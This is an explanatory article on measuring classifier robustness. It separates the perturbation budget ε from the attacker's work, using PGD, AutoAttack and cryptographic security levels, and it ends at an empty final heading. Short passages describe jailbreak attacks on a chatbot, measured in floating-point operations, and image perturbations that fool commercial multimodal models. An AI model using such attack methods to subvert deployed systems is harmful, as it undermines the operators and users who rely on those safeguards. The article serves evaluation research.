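# Perturbation budget and attacker work as separate measures of classifier robustness

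## Adversarial examples, attack algorithms and security levels

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "harmless" or "malware" for a file. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the classifier get it wrong, usually by a change so small that a person would still give the original answer. Most research on adversarial robustness, which is how well classifiers withstand such changes, reports a single percentage, the accuracy that remains when an attacker may alter every input by up to a stated amount. This amount is called the perturbation budget, ε. The percentage does not include attacker work, which is the effort needed to find an adversarial example within that budget.

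Most of the literature deals with neural networks that classify images. Such a network computes a score (a logit) for each class from an image x and outputs the class with the highest score. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition, in which an altered input x′ is an adversarial example for x if it is within distance ε of x and the classifier gets it wrong. Some papers also require the classifier to classify x correctly.

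The distance is normally measured with a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single size. If an attacker changes three numbers by 0.02, 0 and −0.03, the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change, 0.03. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, about 0.036. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes, 0.05, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed, which is two. All the inputs within distance ε of x are called a ball around x, even when the shape is not round (under ℓ∞ it is a cube).

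CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is the field's usual test dataset. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses a budget of ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for CIFAR-10. The denominator is 255 because computers store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which software rescales to lie between 0 and 1 before the network receives them. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. If a pixel has red 120, green 64 and blue 200, the attacker may move red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72 and blue from 192 to 208, which gives 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 permitted colours for that pixel.

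The attacker may do this to all 1,024 pixels at once, because the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change. An image has 3,072 colour values, so the ball holds up to 17³⁰⁷² images with whole-number colours, roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰, which is too many to try. An attacker therefore has to search, and the search may miss adversarial examples that exist. As a result, the accuracy that remains after an attack (measured robust accuracy) can overstate the accuracy against every permitted image (exact robust accuracy) but cannot understate it.

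The attacker's access to the model determines what kind of search is possible. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be a probability for every class or only the predicted class.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box search is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), both to attack networks and to train more resistant ones. PGD needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is about an image. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, which is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as it falls. Training adjusts the weights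 to lower the loss, while PGD keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

The red value of 120 from the example above, with its permitted range of 112 to 128, is enough to follow the procedure:

1. *Random start.* The attack picks a random point in the ball, so every colour value shifts by a random amount of at most 8. Say red begins at 123.
2. *Gradient.* It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each of the 3,072 values, the direction in which a small change makes the loss go up. Say the loss rises when red rises.
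3. *Step.* Every value moves by a fixed step size α in its own direction. Mądry and colleagues used α = 2 for their CIFAR-10 network, which takes red to 125.
4. *Projection.* Any value that has left its permitted range goes back to the nearest permitted one. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, red goes to 127 and then to 129, and projection returns it to 128. Values also have to stay between 0 and 255.
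5. *Repeat and restart.* Steps 2 to 4 run a set number of times. The attack may then begin again from a new random point, and it succeeds on the image if any of the runs ends in a wrong answer.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ),

where L is the loss, y the correct class and Π the projection back into the ball. The formula keeps only the sign of the gradient because under an ℓ∞ bound every value has the same room to move, and the steepest climb uses the same step for all of them. With an ℓ2 bound the step follows the gradient itself, and projection shortens a change that has grown too long.

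Repeating the gradient step can lower accuracy considerably further without increasing ε. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of length ε. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 56.1% after that single step. PGD with the same ε reduced accuracy to 50.0% in seven steps and 45.8% in twenty. Restarting from more random points also strengthens the attack. On their network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 93.2% with one random start and 90.4% with twenty.

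Each step requires one forward pass, which runs the image through the network to compute the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the derivatives for all 3,072 values together. Together they count as one gradient evaluation, the usual unit of white-box work. The sign and the projection add almost no computation. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) evaluated its models with 20 iterations and three restarts, which comes to 60 gradient evaluations for an image that survives them all, or 600,000 for a test set of 10,000 such images. This is a modest run compared with a strong PGD attack, which may need a limit of thousands of iterations to estimate robustness accurately, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025). A step takes the same computation at ε = 2/255 as at ε = 8/255, since ε affects only the random start and the projection.

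Running an attack for more steps does not always make it stronger. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations, so the iteration count is a poor guide to an attack's strength. They also described how PGD can fail outright when all of a network's logits are multiplied by a large constant. Every decision stays the same because the highest logit is still the highest, but the probability of the correct class comes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. This is an example of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attack although adversarial examples remain. One published CIFAR-10 defence behaved like this without any such rescaling. Its accuracy was 79.67%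 under an improved PGD on the cross-entropy loss, but 40.22% under a broader set of attacks with the same ε.

### Minimum-norm attacks and AutoAttack

PGD takes ε as given and looks for the highest loss inside the ball. A second family of attacks turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that produces an error. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of more than a hundred attack implementations, call the two families fixed-budget and minimum-norm. For a change δ to the image x, the two problems are:

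- fixed budget: maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε;
- minimum norm: minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the classifier getting x + δ wrong.

Early minimum-norm attacks combined two aims, a small change and a wrong answer, in one formula and had to tune the weight between them. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) criticises this as wasteful of queries. Newer attacks use a ball whose radius shrinks after each success, to look for a smaller change, and grows after each failure.

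A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each image, whereas a fixed-budget attack returns only success or failure at one ε. Suppose a minimum-norm attack fools a network on four images with changes of 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 12/255. Accuracy is then 75% at ε = 4/255, 50% at 8/255 and 25% at 10/255, all from the same run. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue for reporting the whole curve of accuracy against ε. To draw a comparable curve with a fixed-budget attack, they had to run the attack separately at ten values of ε for each model. The distances are only the smallest the attack found, and a better search may find shorter ones, so the curve has the same optimistic bias as a single accuracy figure.

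A minimum-norm attack does not need an ε, but it still needs a limit on how long it runs. Scionis and colleagues allowed each attack in their pool 500 steps, or 1,000 queries, counting each forward pass and each backward pass as one query.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein put together and RobustBench adopted as its standard test, runs four attacks in sequence. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third is FAB, a minimum-norm attack, and the fourth is Square Attack, a black-box random search with 5,000 queries. Each white-box run gets 100 iterations. Each attack runs only on images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as broken if any attack succeeds. FAB uses more computation per iteration than the PGD versions, which make one forward and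 one backward pass, while FAB makes two forward passes and one backward, according to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019).

### Security levels in cryptography

Researchers on adversarial examples have borrowed from cryptography before. Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, a rule they take from Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers. Cryptographers also have an established way to state how much work an attack takes.

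The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *security strength* in bits. A system has S bits of security if an attacker needs roughly 2ˢ basic operations to break it. The cipher AES-128 has a 128-bit key, so an attacker who tries every key faces 2¹²⁸ of them, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tested a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. If no better attack is known, the cipher has 128-bit security. The security level therefore depends on the best known attack. If a cryptanalyst found a way to break AES-128 in 2¹⁰⁰ operations, its level would fall to 100 bits, even though the cipher itself had not changed.

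A security level has meaning only once someone has defined what counts as a break, which cryptographers do by describing a game. In a common one for public-key encryption, the attacker knows the public key and can submit ciphertexts of their choice and read the decryptions. The attacker then names two messages, receives an encryption of one of them chosen at random, and has to guess which it is. They can still request decryptions of any ciphertext except that one. The attacker wins by guessing right noticeably more often than half the time.

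NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, the requirements for new encryption schemes meant to withstand quantum computers, keeps the game and the number in separate clauses. The clause on the game describes it as "a statement of what NIST will consider to be a relevant attack", and lets the attacker have up to 2⁶⁴ decryptions for the purpose of estimating strength. A later clause defines five categories of strength. To qualify for the lowest, a scheme must be such that any attack that wins the game takes at least about as much computation as a search for an AES-128 key, which NIST puts at 2¹⁴³ logic gates on an ordinary computer. (The figure exceeds 2¹²⁸ because testing a single key takes thousands of gates.)

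Changing the rules can completely change the work needed to break the same scheme. ElGamal encryption, a public-key scheme from the 1980s, takes a great deal of computation to break by published methods on ordinary computers if the keys are long and the attacker gets no decryptions. Under the rules of the game above, the attacker can break it immediately by doubling one number in the ciphertext, which makes it formally a new ciphertext, then asking for its decryption and halving the answer.

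Mądry and colleagues used both parts of this scheme, the rules that limit the attacker and the measure of the attacker's work. They wrote that the set of permitted changes "formalizes the manipulative power of the adversary", and elsewhere in the paper they compared the restriction to gradient-based attacks with cryptography's restriction to attackers who have limited computing time. The distinction is easier to miss in everyday use, because "robust at 8/255" sounds much like "secure at 128 bits", and in both phrases a larger number makes a stronger claim. Being a number does not make ε a measure of work, since the 2⁶⁴ decryptions are also a number and NIST counts them among the rules, as a limit on what the attacker may request. Whether ε belongs with the rules or with the measure of work has to be decided on other grounds.

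## The perturbation budget: which inputs the attacker may submit

To decide whether an attack on a photograph succeeded, a referee subtracts the original from the altered copy, checks that the difference is no larger than ε, and compares the classifier's answer for the copy with the correct label. The referee does not need to know how the attacker found the copy or how much work the search took, and cannot tell how much work it took from the copy itself. So ε belongs with the rules of the game, where NIST puts its description of a relevant attack.

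Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, also treated ε as a rule of the game. They found that well over fifty papers on defences assumed much the same game, in which the attacker receives an input drawn from the data and may add a change of norm at most ε. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise calls the norm and radius "part of the robustness specification".

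The rules also apply to researchers who try to break a defence. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to resist ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. An adversarial example with a small ℓ∞ change may be worth publishing, but it refutes the claim only if its ℓ2 change is also within 1.5.

### How researchers choose ε

Researchers choose ε so that changes within the budget leave the correct answer the same. The usual definition assumes that small changes "do not change the true class of the input", as Carlini and colleagues put it. Croce and colleagues give the same reason for RobustBench's limits, which include an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet photographs. This reasoning does not depend on the attacker's hardware or deadline. Faster computers would not change which altered pictures still show a horse, so they would be no reason to change ε.

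The assumption is only roughly true at 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, then had three members of their team and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 altered images it misclassified. They judged that 727 of these no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of the 727, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. An attacker who submits such an image wins under the rules, although the classifier has arguably made no mistake. Without the 727 images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49%. The study was small and the judges were not independent, but it shows that a norm can admit images that the rule was meant to exclude.

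A change that preserves the label may still be visible. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people recognised images altered by 8/255 as altered more than 80% of the time. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) calls a change of 16/255 on CIFAR-10 barely detectable, based on its authors' own inspection of examples. It also says that people stop recognising the class at about 30/255, which is hard to reconcile with the 727 images. The difference may be partly due to which networks were attacked, since Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more often. There is less doubt about much larger budgets. At 0.5, half the full range, the attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guess.

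Even where it holds, the argument from labels sets only an upper limit on the budget. If every picture within 8/255 keeps its label, so does every picture within 4/255, and the argument does not favour either value. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) makes this objection and reports finding no rigorous justification for the usual budgets. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) also describes the usual values as arbitrary, and departs from usual practice by proposing to choose the ε at which attacks succeed at a target rate. If that rate came from a limited search, the budget would depend partly on attacker work, because a better search would reach the target at a smaller ε.

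### A larger budget can only help the attacker

The ball B(x, ε) contains every input within distance ε of x. If ε₁ < ε₂, then B(x, ε₂) contains all of B(x, ε₁). An altered image that fools the classifier at ε = 4/255 therefore also counts as a success at ε = 8/255, so exact robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows.

The same holds for an attacker with limited resources. Let A(ε, w) be the classifier's accuracy against the best attacker who has budget ε and can spend work w. Then

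A(ε₂, w) ≤ A(ε₁, w) whenever ε₁ < ε₂,

because the attacker with the larger budget can run the attack that was best for the smaller one, at the same cost, and submit what it finds. In the words of Gilmer and colleagues, "a more powerful adversary can always mimic a weaker one".

Measured accuracy sometimes rises with ε because an attack program may miss successful inputs that the budget allows. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read marks on ballots, reports a network whose accuracy was 0 at ε = 64/255 and 45.3% at 255/255. At 255/255 the attacker may replace the picture with any other, including all the pictures that had worked at 64/255. The exact robust accuracy is therefore 0 at both budgets, and the 45.3% comes entirely from a poor search. Many attacks use ε to set their starting point or step length, so a larger value can make the search less effective. Carlini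 and colleagues advise evaluators to suspect the attack whenever its success rate falls as ε rises.

### The comparison with key length

The number of images in a ball can be written as a power of two, like the number of possible keys of a given length. At ε = 8/255, a CIFAR-10 image has 17³⁰⁷² variants, or about 2¹²⁵⁵⁷, ignoring the few colour values that run into the limits of 0 and 255. At ε = 1/255, each value has three settings instead of 17, so there are 3³⁰⁷² variants, or about 2⁴⁸⁶⁹.

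Raising ε from 1/255 to 8/255 makes the attacker's task no harder, since the larger ball contains the smaller one. These exponents therefore don't work like key lengths. If they did, the increase would add 7,688 bits of security, and both balls would be far beyond the reach of any search.

Proving by enumeration that no permitted image fools the classifier does require checking all 2¹²⁵⁵⁷ of them. But an attacker needs only one success, and even with random guessing, the average number of tries depends on the fraction of permitted images that fool the classifier, not on the size of the ball. If that fraction is one in a million, random guessing takes a million tries on average, whether the ball holds 2⁴⁸⁶⁹ images or 2¹²⁵⁵⁷.

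Gradient attacks need far fewer tries. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, cite a result that as few as three steps of the basic iterative method (PGD without the random start), each of size 0.01, could reduce the accuracy of leading undefended ImageNet networks to about 2%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, three such steps move each value by at most 0.03, or seven whole levels on the 0–255 scale. A 224 × 224 color image has about 2⁵⁸⁸⁰⁰⁰ variants within that distance.

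A linear classifier shows how so few steps can be enough. Suppose it computes a score w·x + b from the 3,072 values of an image, and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "truck" if it is not. The attacker wants to lower a cat's score. The best change reduces every value that has a positive weight by ε and raises every value that has a negative weight by ε, which gives

lowest score in the ball = w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁,

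where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. If every weight has size 0.01, the sum is 30.72. With ε = 8/255 the attacker can lower the score by 0.96, and with ε = 1/255 by 0.12. For a cat with a score of 0.5, one gradient evaluation produces an adversarial example in the larger ball. In the smaller ball, the same single evaluation shows that none of the 2⁴⁸⁶⁹ images will work.

Close to an image, a real network can behave much like a linear one. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, let PGD change only a randomly chosen fraction of an image's values. For ℓ∞ budgets, the success rate depended almost entirely on ε multiplied by that fraction, as the linear formula predicts. Changing a tenth of the values by up to 40/255 worked about as well as changing all of them by up to 4/255.

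Key length predicts the work of attacking a good cipher because each extra bit doubles the number of wrong keys without adding a right one. A larger ε, by contrast, may add successful images and never removes any. There is also no known way to tell that an AES key is nearly correct. Even with 127 of its 128 bits right, its output looks as random as any other wrong key's, so the attacker has to test complete keys. With the linear classifier, each value that moves in the right direction lowers the score a little, and the attacker can make the 3,072 choices separately.

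A cipher can have a long key and still be easy to break. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has 26! possible keys, or about 2⁸⁸. A machine testing a trillion keys a second would need about 13 million years to try them all, but people solve these ciphers by hand because each correct guess makes part of the message readable. Carlini and colleagues warn of a similar problem with defences that make random choices each time they classify an image. The number of possible choices may be exponentially large without making the attack exponentially harder, since an image that fools the classifier under a moderate number of them often fools it under the rest.

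*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tests this directly on current systems. Its attack alters an image so that a commercial chatbot mistakes it for a different image chosen by the attacker. The success rates below are averages over GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with the default of 300 iterations.

| Budget ε | Settings per colour value | Equivalent key bits per colour value | Attacks that succeeded |
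|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 9 | 3.2 | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 17 | 4.1 | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 33 | 5.0 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 65 | 6.0 | 80.0% |

Adding a single bit to a key halves the chance that a search with a fixed number of attempts will succeed. Each row here adds about one bit for every colour value in the picture, yet the attack succeeds more often.

Adding pixels has a similar effect. For two-layer networks trained without any defence, *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) proves, under assumptions about the data, that the ℓ∞ change needed to fool the network shrinks towards zero as images gain values that carry no extra information. Doubling an image's height and width without adding detail would quadruple its "key length" and, by this result, make the network easier to fool.

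A larger ε can mean more work in one respect. Carlini and colleagues note that, for a given step size, the number of iterations an attack needs to converge is generally proportional to the distortion allowed. Going from 1/255 to 8/255 might then take eight times as many steps, while the number of images grows by a factor of 2⁷⁶⁸⁸. The attacker uses those extra steps to find the worst image in the ball, but one who only wants an error can stop at the first misclassified image.

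### When the change itself costs something

On a computer, changing a pixel by eight steps takes no more work than changing it by one. In other settings, a larger change is harder to make or less useful to the attacker, so ε can look like a measure of work. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars has to print and attach them. A malware author can alter a program only in ways that leave it working. A spammer can replace "cheap pills" with vaguer wording to get past a filter, but the message may sell fewer pills.

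This is the effort of making a change, which is separate from the effort of finding one that works. If someone published a sticker pattern that fools every car, other attackers would no longer have to search for a pattern, but they would still have to print and mount one for each sign. With a digital image, making a change takes almost no effort, whatever its size, and nearly all the effort goes into the search.

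A limit on the cost of making an input is part of the perturbation budget, because it restricts which inputs the attacker may submit. Cost replaces the norm, and the perturbation set becomes every x′ for which c(x, x′) ≤ C, where c is the cost of turning x into x′ and C is the highest cost the attacker will accept. Lowd and Meek modelled attackers with a cost function of this general kind in 2005. Raising C, like raising ε, can only help the attacker, because it never removes inputs from the set. The set may look nothing like a norm ball, since it can exclude small changes and include large ones. Changing one byte of a malicious program may stop it from running, which rules out that change, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that malware writers already encrypt the whole payload and randomise the code that unlocks it. Spammers also draw image advertisements from scratch, which leaves no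 original x from which to measure a distance.

Gilmer and colleagues use such cases to argue that small-norm rules describe few real attackers. A subtle adversarial stop sign takes effort and expertise, and may not work on the car's actual system. Knocking the sign over is easier and works every time. They accept that a malware classifier with known errors may still be useful if it relies on features that are hard for the attacker to alter. The protection comes from the difficulty of making the change, so it would remain even if the attacker knew exactly which change to make.

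The two costs combine when an attacker has to build each candidate to test it. Suppose a sticker pattern costs $20 to print and mount, and the attacker has to try 50 patterns on real signs before one works. The search costs $1,000, and each further sign costs $20. An attacker with a copy of the car's software could test the patterns on a computer instead, which would replace the $1,000 search with some computing time but still leave a cost of $20 per sign.

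### "Strength", "budget" and "effort"

Attacker work and ε are easy to confuse because papers use "strength" for both. It often means the size of the change. Haldar and colleagues write of "the strength of ℓ2, ℓ∞ attack required to misclassify the sample", and *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) refers to an "ε strong adversary". Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, plot accuracy separately against ε and attacker work, and define attack strength as "the number of iterations or model queries". *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* calls an attack stronger if it causes more misclassifications, and weighs that strength against the computation it requires.

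Carlini and colleagues use "stronger" in two senses in one paper. They call attacks that allow more distortion "strictly stronger", and elsewhere recommend "a stronger set of hyperparameters", such as more iterations. The difference matters when someone reports that a stronger attack has broken a defence. If the attack ran for longer within the same ε, the original robustness figure was too high, but if it used a larger ε, the figure may still be correct.

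"Budget" is just as ambiguous. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) uses "attack budgets" for both the size of the change and a limit of 100 to 1,000 queries. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) lists "3 budgets", which are ε and two iteration counts. *RobustBlack* (2024) avoids confusion by specifying "perturbation and computation budgets". In RobustBench, Croce and colleagues use "budgets" for their values of ε and "computational budget" for the computation needed to evaluate a model.

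In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), ε is the length of a single step, not the perturbation budget. After T steps, the ℓ2 norm of the whole change is at most √T · ε, so a limit of 2 on that norm allows 100 steps of 0.2 or 400 steps of 0.1. The attack can therefore trade the size of the change against the number of queries, but the attacker chooses ε, whereas the rules would set a perturbation budget.

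Godfrey and colleagues write that attackers must "put increasing effort into finding adversarial examples" as they control a smaller share of the input. They measured PGD's success rate at different values of ε. Their main results do not report how many iterations or how much time the attacks needed, so "effort" there means that success was rarer or required a larger change.

The phrase "budget consumed" has two meanings within the paper by Sheatsley and colleagues. They argue that measuring attacks only by a norm ignores attackers with limited computing resources, and they define a combined budget,

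B = (ℓp norm of the change) + θ × (time taken to compute it),

where θ sets how much time matters. In their comparison with known attacks, however, the budget consumed is the norm alone. On MNIST they list PGD at 0.29 and one of the AutoAttack versions of PGD at 0.24, which are the sizes of ℓ∞ change at which accuracy fell below 1%. Both attacks ran for 1,000 iterations, and the figures do not reflect how long either took.

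The combined version includes time, but it lets an attacker trade time for perturbation size. With θ = 1, a change of 0.1 that took 0.2 units of time has the same total as a change of 0.2 that took 0.1. Under a cap on B, the largest permitted change would depend on how quickly the attacker found it. The same altered picture could count as a success for a fast attacker and a failure for a slow one, even though the classifier's answer and the correct label are the same for both.

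## Attacker work: what it costs to find such an input

Evans's (2019) summer-school lectures on computer security, *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, divide an attacker's capabilities into what they know, what they can do and how much of a resource they can use. White-box or black-box access belongs to the first category, ε to the second and attacker work, w, to the third. Attacker work is the amount of a resource, in a stated unit, that an attacker uses to find a successful input.

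For a single image x, the work to break, T(x, ε), is the work a particular attack does before it first finds an adversarial example within ε. If the attack never finds one, T is infinite. T depends on the attack as well as the image. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues) describes an attack that lets the change exceed ε for part of the search and then brings it back within the limit. On one CIFAR-10 network, this attack broke 18 images that AutoAttack had missed. When AutoAttack was run on those images with 100 different random seeds, 10 of the 18 survived every run. For these 10 images, T is modest for the relaxation attack but appears to be infinite for AutoAttack, judging by those runs.

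### Units

| Unit | Attackers it suits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient evaluations | White-box | The size of the model |
| Queries | Black-box | Computation on the attacker's own machines, and differences in cost between queries |
| Floating-point operations | Anyone whose main expense is computing | Fees, delays and idle hardware |
| Time | Anyone with a deadline | The number and speed of the machines |
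| Money | Anyone who pays for computing, access or labour | Differences in price between attackers and from year to year |
| Expert hours | People who design attacks or write inputs by hand | Differences in skill, and all machine computation |

Money is the only one of these units that can express the combined cost of unlike resources, such as a graphics processor, a thousand queries and a week of an expert's time. It is also the least stable unit, since an attacker who already owns the processor pays less than one who rents it.

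An attack that makes few queries can still require a lot of computation. In a transfer attack, the attacker finds an adversarial example for models on their own computer and submits it to the target, hoping it works there too. This takes one query, but that count leaves out every gradient evaluation the attacker ran on their own models. Evans gives a success rate of about 3% for such attacks on ImageNet when the attacker wanted a particular wrong class. Attacks that estimate the target's gradient from its outputs nearly always succeeded, but took more than 10,000 queries per image.

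The word "query" can also mean different things. Cinà and colleagues limit each attack in their benchmark to 2,000 passes, counting forward and backward passes alike, as Scionis and colleagues do. By that count, a gradient evaluation is two queries, although it takes about as much computation as three forward passes. A white-box attack that uses all 2,000 passes for gradient evaluations therefore does about 50% more computation than a black-box attack that uses 2,000 forward passes.

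Counting floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications in a pass through the network, avoids this problem. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) uses this count to compare jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a chatbot to answer requests it should refuse. The total covers every model the attack runs, including any that rewrite the prompt or judge the answer. The paper estimates a forward pass at two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations per token. The most successful attack compared took a median of 3.42 × 10¹⁶ operations against one such model, Llama 2 7B, when no filter screened the input. That is enough for the model to process about 2.4 million tokens.

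### A thousand gradient evaluations in other units

Suppose a white-box attacker spends 1,000 gradient evaluations on an image classifier whose forward pass takes 5 billion operations (5 gigaflops). Boreiko and colleagues count a backward pass as two forward ones, a common convention, which gives

- forward pass: 5 × 10⁹ operations;
- backward pass: 10 × 10⁹ operations;
- one gradient evaluation: 15 × 10⁹ operations;
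- 1,000 gradient evaluations: 1.5 × 10¹³ operations, or about 2⁴⁴.

An accelerator, a chip built for this kind of arithmetic, would finish the attack in 0.15 seconds at 10¹⁴ operations a second. At a rental price of $3 an hour, that costs about a hundredth of a cent. A single small image may leave most of the chip idle, but even at a tenth of that speed the attack would take 1.5 seconds.

The attack's 44 bits of work can't be compared directly with the 128 bits of an AES key, because the exponent depends on the unit. The 44 bits count floating-point operations, which are very small units of work, and the same attack takes only 2¹⁰ gradient evaluations. NIST estimates that an AES-128 key search takes 2¹⁴³ logic gates. If each floating-point operation took 10,000 gates, the attack would take about 2⁵⁷, and the key search would still be 2⁸⁶ times as much work.

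The number of gradient evaluations is just as uninformative without the size of the model. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a forward pass over a 500-token prompt takes about 7 × 10¹² operations, and a gradient evaluation takes about three times as many. 1,000 gradient evaluations therefore take about 2.1 × 10¹⁶ operations, which is 1,400 times the figure for the image classifier.

An operation count also doesn't show how much time the attacker can save by adding machines. A key search is easy to divide among a million computers, but the steps of PGD have to run one after another, because each gradient depends on the image that the previous step produced. Extra chips would let the attacker run more restarts or attack more images at the same time, but a single run of 1,000 steps would take about as long as before.

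### What to include in the total

Someone has to design an attack before anyone can run it. Suppose the design takes an expert 100 hours and the finished program then needs one second per image. An attacker who alters only one image needs all 100 hours of design work for it, but over a million images the design time averages 0.36 seconds each, which is less than the computing time.

Much of an attack's design may already exist. Carlini (2021), in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, a talk about a project that broke 13 published defences, remarks that the literature has so many attack ideas that an attacker facing a new defence can "just reuse one". A reviewer of the project's paper complained that "defenses are broken by existing techniques", which means that the attackers had little to invent. Choosing and adapting a technique still takes an expert's time, which a count of gradient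 evaluations does not include.

Adversarial examples can be reusable too. A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a classifier on many inputs, so the attacker needs only one search. *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (Evans, 2018) describes a similar result for malicious PDF files. An evolutionary search altered each file at random, kept the promising variants and checked that they still behaved maliciously. One insertion worked on 162 of the 500 files, so an attacker who knew about it could try it first and skip the search for about a third of them.

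Boreiko and colleagues point out that measured work can be zero, since a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would register as an attack with no floating-point operations. They add that two of the attacks they tested start from prompts or suffixes that someone prepared in advance, so the measurement leaves out part of the work. They defend the measure on the grounds that developers are likely to patch their models against ready-made text, which soon makes it useless to an attacker. This defence is weaker for a model whose weights are public, because an attacker can keep using the old version. A figure of zero correctly measures the work left for the next attacker but underestimates the work it took to break the model the first time.

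The total also depends on whether the evaluator counts queries used in failed attacks. Suppose an attacker allows up to 1,000 queries per image and succeeds on 50 of 100 images, each after 200 queries. The average over the successful attacks is 200 queries. The failed attacks used another 50,000 queries, and including them raises the average to 1,200 queries per success.

Attackers who can choose their targets may need much less work. Evans reports that one black-box attack on CIFAR-10 averaged 60,378 queries per image, but only 15,795 for the 20 images that needed the fewest. For a white-box attack, the corresponding averages were 82 and 3.6 iterations. To benefit, the attacker has to predict which images will need little work. In one method from the 2019 lectures, the attacker first attacks their own models, then starts on the target with the images that took the fewest steps. Against a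 CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, this method succeeded on 10 of 1,000 images with about 20 queries in total, compared with about 24,000 when the images were taken in random order. Anyone who sets a limit on work therefore has to specify whether it applies to each input or to the whole collection, and whether the attacker may choose which inputs to attack.

### Queries that raise an alarm

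Adding up queries assumes that they all cost the same. This is reasonable when a service charges a fixed fee for each one, but Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that it rarely holds for classifiers that guard something. A platform that screens uploads for banned content will let thousands of ordinary pictures through without comment. If it flags an upload as bad, it may slow the account down or close it. They propose

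cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag),

where the second price is much higher than the first.

Which of two attacks costs less can depend on the prices assigned to queries and flags. Suppose attack A makes 1,000 queries, 500 of which raise a flag, and attack B makes 5,000 queries, 100 of which raise a flag. If each query costs a tenth of a cent and flags cost nothing, A costs $1 and B costs $5. If each flag also costs the attacker $1 in replacement accounts, A costs $501 and B costs $105.

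Debenedetti and colleagues found that more than half the queries of existing attacks of this kind would raise a flag, so a low query total can be misleading. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects to counting only flagged queries, because attacks designed to avoid flags made millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, which can also be expensive. Since prices differ between platforms, Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both counts so that readers can apply their own prices.

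### The evaluator's bill

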